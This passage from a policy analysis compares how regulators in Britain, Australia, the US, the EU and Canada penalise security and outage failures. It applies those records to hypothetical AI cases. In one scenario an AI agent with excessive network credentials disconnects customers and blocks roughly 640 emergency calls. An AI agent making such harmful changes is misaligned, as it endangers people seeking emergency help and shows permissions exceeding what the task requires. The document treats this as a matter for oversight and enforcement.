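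Authorities can also order a company to publicise aspects of its breach, as the law firm William Fry notes, and if the company is an essential entity, they can ultimately seek to temporarily ban its chief executive from managing it. They need a sign of a breach before inspecting a less critical company, but that sign can come from other authorities, customers or the media, according to the recitals reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VII*. A newspaper report that an AI agent had disconnected a small network could therefore be enough to start an inspection.

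Canada's new Act is not in force, so it has no enforcement record. The new telecoms powers have been law for less than six months. Orders under them can be secret, so the absence of public orders is weak evidence that ministers have not used them.

Provincial grid regulators are the nearest Canadian comparison. *MSA Compliance Review 2025* describes how the MSA, Alberta's market watchdog, encourages companies to report their own breaches of market rules and reliability standards. Companies that do so may receive a lower penalty or none. The federal regulators could also encourage self-reporting when the Act takes effect. It would suit AI duties well, because an operator usually notices a missed drift check long before an inspector does.

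### Fines for failures without an attacker

Regulators have been much more willing to act when a failure of ordinary technology stopped people from reaching the emergency services. The most important case for AI came in Britain under a security law rather than a separate rule about outages.

On 25 June 2023, a network fault affected BT's handling of emergency calls from 06:24 to 16:56, according to Ofcom's *BT fined £17.5m for 999 call-handling failures* (2024). No attacker was involved, but nearly 14,000 call attempts failed, and for about an hour nobody calling 999 could reach one of BT's call handlers.

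In its *Investigation into BT following 999 emergency call service outage* (2023), Ofcom found that BT had broken its duty to take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to prepare for security compromises. The duty applied because British telecoms law counts an outage as a security compromise. BT did not have clearly defined and tested procedures for dealing with such a failure, and its backup system had too little capacity and functionality to limit the damage.

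Ofcom reduced BT's fine by 30%, from £25 million to £17.5 million, because BT admitted liability and settled. Even the reduced fine was larger than the current maximum under the NIS Regulations. Ofcom considered several other possible breaches, including of rules on emergency calls, but decided to concentrate on the security duties.

In the BT case, Ofcom used a security law against a company that nobody had attacked, which people often doubt a regulator would do under an effect-based definition. The duty it applied was broad and didn't mention the technology that failed, so Ofcom could have made the same legal argument if an AI agent had caused the outage.

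Australia brought its cases under emergency-call rules. On 8 November 2023, Optus lost its national network for much of the day after a routine software upgrade on a connected network led to a flood of routing changes. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA) reports in *Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024) that 2,145 people could not reach the emergency service. Optus then failed to check on the welfare of 369 people who had tried to call. ACMA's chair said the outage should have been preventable.

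Telstra's failure was smaller but more instructive about fallbacks. On 1 March 2024, a disruption hampered its emergency call centre for 90 minutes, and staff turned to a list of backup phone numbers. Because several of the numbers were wrong, 127 calls did not get through in the normal way, according to ACMA's *Telstra pays $3 million penalty for Triple Zero outage* (2024). ACMA found 473 breaches. An inspector could have found the errors in advance by ringing the numbers.

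Optus had another major outage on 18 September 2025, after a firewall upgrade, ten months after ACMA announced the first penalty. In July 2026 ACMA (2026) took Optus's mobile subsidiary to the Federal Court, alleging 1,005 breaches of two duties to connect emergency calls. ACMA said the recurrence was one of its reasons for suing. The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per contravention, so the theoretical total is about A$251 million. The court has not decided the case. The first penalty of A$12 million was evidently not enough to prevent this outage, but one company's experience can't show whether fines deter outages in general.

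American regulators have brought similar cases. After the call-routing failure of April 2014, the FCC reached settlements of $16 million with CenturyLink and $3.4 million with Verizon, but only $1.4 million with Intrado, the contractor whose software had failed. In August 2024 AT&T agreed to pay $950,000 over a 2023 outage in which more than 400 emergency calls failed. A contractor's technician had accidentally disabled part of AT&T's emergency call network during a test, which had not gone through the company's usual technical review because it was not part of planned maintenance. Much like the telecoms operator's agent, the technician had permission to be on the network and made a bad change.

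In May 2022, PHMSA, the pipeline safety regulator, proposed a penalty of about $986,000 against Colonial for control-room failings that inspectors had identified in 2020, before the ransomware attack. Most of the proposed amount was for inadequate preparation to run the pipeline manually. PHMSA argued that this had contributed to the disruption when Colonial shut down the pipeline in 2021 and then had to restart it.

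The law firm Vinson & Elkins objected in *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually* that such a penalty could discourage companies from shutting down during an attack. It argued that PHMSA had overlooked the safety benefit of stopping a pipeline that someone else might be able to control. The worry is reasonable, because a control-room manager who expects a fine for a slow restart may wait too long before stopping. But the alleged breach was the lack of preparation, which existed whether or not Colonial shut down. A regulator can reduce this incentive to delay by penalising a missing fallback when an inspector finds it, without making the amount depend on what happens after a cautious shutdown. The same would apply to an engineer deciding whether to disconnect an AI agent.

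In January 2026, after a two-year investigation, PHMSA proposed a much larger penalty of $9.6 million, a record, for a November 2023 spill of about 1.1 million gallons of oil into the Gulf. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that PHMSA alleged 11 violations, including deficiencies in leak detection and emergency response. Four contributed to the penalty and the rest led to warnings. The spill was about 35 times as large as the one in the leak case, so the pipeline company there could expect a much smaller penalty, if any. But PHMSA is clearly prepared to penalise deficiencies in leak detection.

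### What a small number of fines can prove

The two groups of cases differ because failed emergency calls are easier for a regulator to detect than neglected security programmes. When emergency calls fail, customers complain, journalists investigate, and the phone company's own records show how many calls were lost. Neglecting a security programme may have no visible consequence for years, so a regulator has to look for it.

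A lack of fines alone doesn't show whether operators comply, they fix problems when asked, inspectors miss the problems, or regulators are reluctant to act. Suppose a country has 400 operators, of which 40 don't monitor their AI models for drift. Each year, the regulator inspects a third of all operators, notices the failing at a quarter of the inspected operators that have it, and takes formal action in a tenth of those cases. It will take formal action about once every three years (40 × 1/3 × 1/4 × 1/10 = 0.33 a year).

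If only 4 of the 400 operators in a second country have the failing, but inspectors always notice it and act, they will take formal action about 1.3 times a year. The second country has a tenth as many negligent operators as the first but four times as much enforcement, so ranking the two by fines would wrongly make the second look more negligent.

The evidence points to different explanations across these regimes. Britain's official review suggests that regulators are poor at detecting breaches and reluctant to act on them. The TSA audit suggests weak follow-up, since the agency found breaches but lost track of them. On the American grid, regulators are good at detecting paperwork failings, and penalties are low mostly because policy is lenient towards companies that come forward. Australia publishes too little to choose between explanations, and the EU and Canada have barely started enforcing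 their rules.

Random inspections would give a much better answer. If a regulator examined how 30 randomly chosen operators monitored their models and found no failings, it could be fairly confident that fewer than one operator in ten had a failing. (If a tenth of all operators had one, the chance that a sample of 30 would include none of them is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.) This assumes that inspectors would recognise a failing. The regulator could publish the result without naming any operator or revealing a weakness to attackers.

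### Detailed standards and broad duties

The enforcement record also helps regulators writing AI duties choose between a detailed standard and a broad duty to take appropriate measures.

Detailed standards are easier to enforce before anything goes wrong. An auditor can check compliance with NERC's 35-day patch rule by knowing only when a patch came out and when staff assessed it. A company can run the same check and report a violation before the auditor arrives. This is a large part of why NERC has hundreds of recorded violations while British regulators have a few dozen improvement plans.

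But checking whether companies met deadlines rewards good record-keeping, which is only partly related to security. A grid company can assess every patch within 35 days and still make poor decisions about which to install. An AI standard that required weekly drift reports could have the same problem, because an operator could comply by filing each report on time even as the reported errors grew large enough to cause a power cut.

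Detailed standards also take years to change. The Federal Register (2026) traces one recent update, CIP-003-11, to a review that NERC published in October 2022. The federal commission proposed to approve the standard in September 2025 and issued its final rule in March 2026, almost three and a half years after the review. If work on a standard for AI agents had begun on the same day as that update, it would have begun before ChatGPT was released, and its drafters could not have anticipated much of what operators now want agents to do.

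A broad duty avoids most of this delay. In the BT case, Parliament did not have to predict the fault in BT's network. But enforcement took 13 months, even though BT admitted liability, and started only after thousands of emergency calls had failed. Broad duties also give companies less certainty about what they have to do. More than half of the operators in the British survey reported challenges implementing the Regulations, and the UK Government review called for more consistency between the regulators of different industries.

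Regulators can combine detailed rules with a broad duty by specifying a few checks and leaving the operator to set the technical limits. A rule like NERC's TOP-010 could require every operator to set an error limit for any model it relies on for supply decisions, and to record what it did when the error passed that limit. An auditor could verify both steps for a forecasting model, a leak detector or a type of model not yet invented. If a grid company set a limit of 2,000 megawatts and its model's error would never get that high, the regulator could still use the broad duty to argue that the limit was inappropriate. TSA moved from fixed measures to required outcomes for similar reasons, although its tracking problems suggest that it will need better records to make that approach work.

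### How regulators might enforce an AI duty

Of the three test cases, the agent case is the most likely to end in a fine. It could block roughly 640 emergency calls. Optus paid about A$5,600 for each person who could not get through in 2023, a figure that includes the penalty for missed welfare checks. At that rate, the telecoms operator would pay about A$3.6 million in Australia. The theoretical maximum, at A$250,000 a call, would be A$160 million. In Britain, Ofcom would ask, as it asked BT, whether the company had tested procedures for such a failure and whether the backup was good enough. An operator that had never practised revoking its agent's credentials would struggle to satisfy Ofcom on either point.

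However, the fine would come only after the harm, and only because the agent disconnected so many people. Under most of these regimes, regulators would not notice the same agent with the same credentials at a company where it had not yet made a mistake. They could start by checking the credentials, because excessive permissions are recorded. An inspector can compare what the agent is allowed to change with what its job requires, just as she could have checked Telstra's phone list.

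The forecast case would be much harder to enforce. Sixty thousand customers without power for two hours would get the regulator's attention, but the company would say that forecasts are sometimes wrong and that its reserves covered most of the gap. In the BT case, Ofcom relied on the missing procedures and the weak backup, so it did not have to show that BT should have prevented the original fault. An energy regulator could answer the company the same way, by pointing to the lack of a weekly comparison and of a simpler backup forecast. The British regulator would have a stronger case once the Bill takes effect, but NERC could not bring one under the CIP standards.

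Judging by these enforcement records, the pipeline company in the leak case would probably pay the fine and its supplier would not. Pacific Gas and Electric's contractor paid no penalty to NERC, and Intrado paid the FCC only because it was providing a regulated emergency call service. Fining the operator may still help, because an operator that has paid $2.7 million for a contractor's mistake will negotiate its next contract more carefully, if it has the bargaining power.

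If regulators treat AI faults with the same leniency that NERC and the Alberta watchdog offer, they will need to limit it. A company that reports the same missed drift check three years in a row should no longer receive that leniency.

The first enforcement notice about an operator's AI will probably influence other companies more than its size would suggest, because they have no precedent to study, and that is a good reason to publish it. If a regulator ordered a telecoms company to limit an AI agent's permissions and explained why, without disclosing the network's layout, engineers at other telecoms companies could check their own agents that week.
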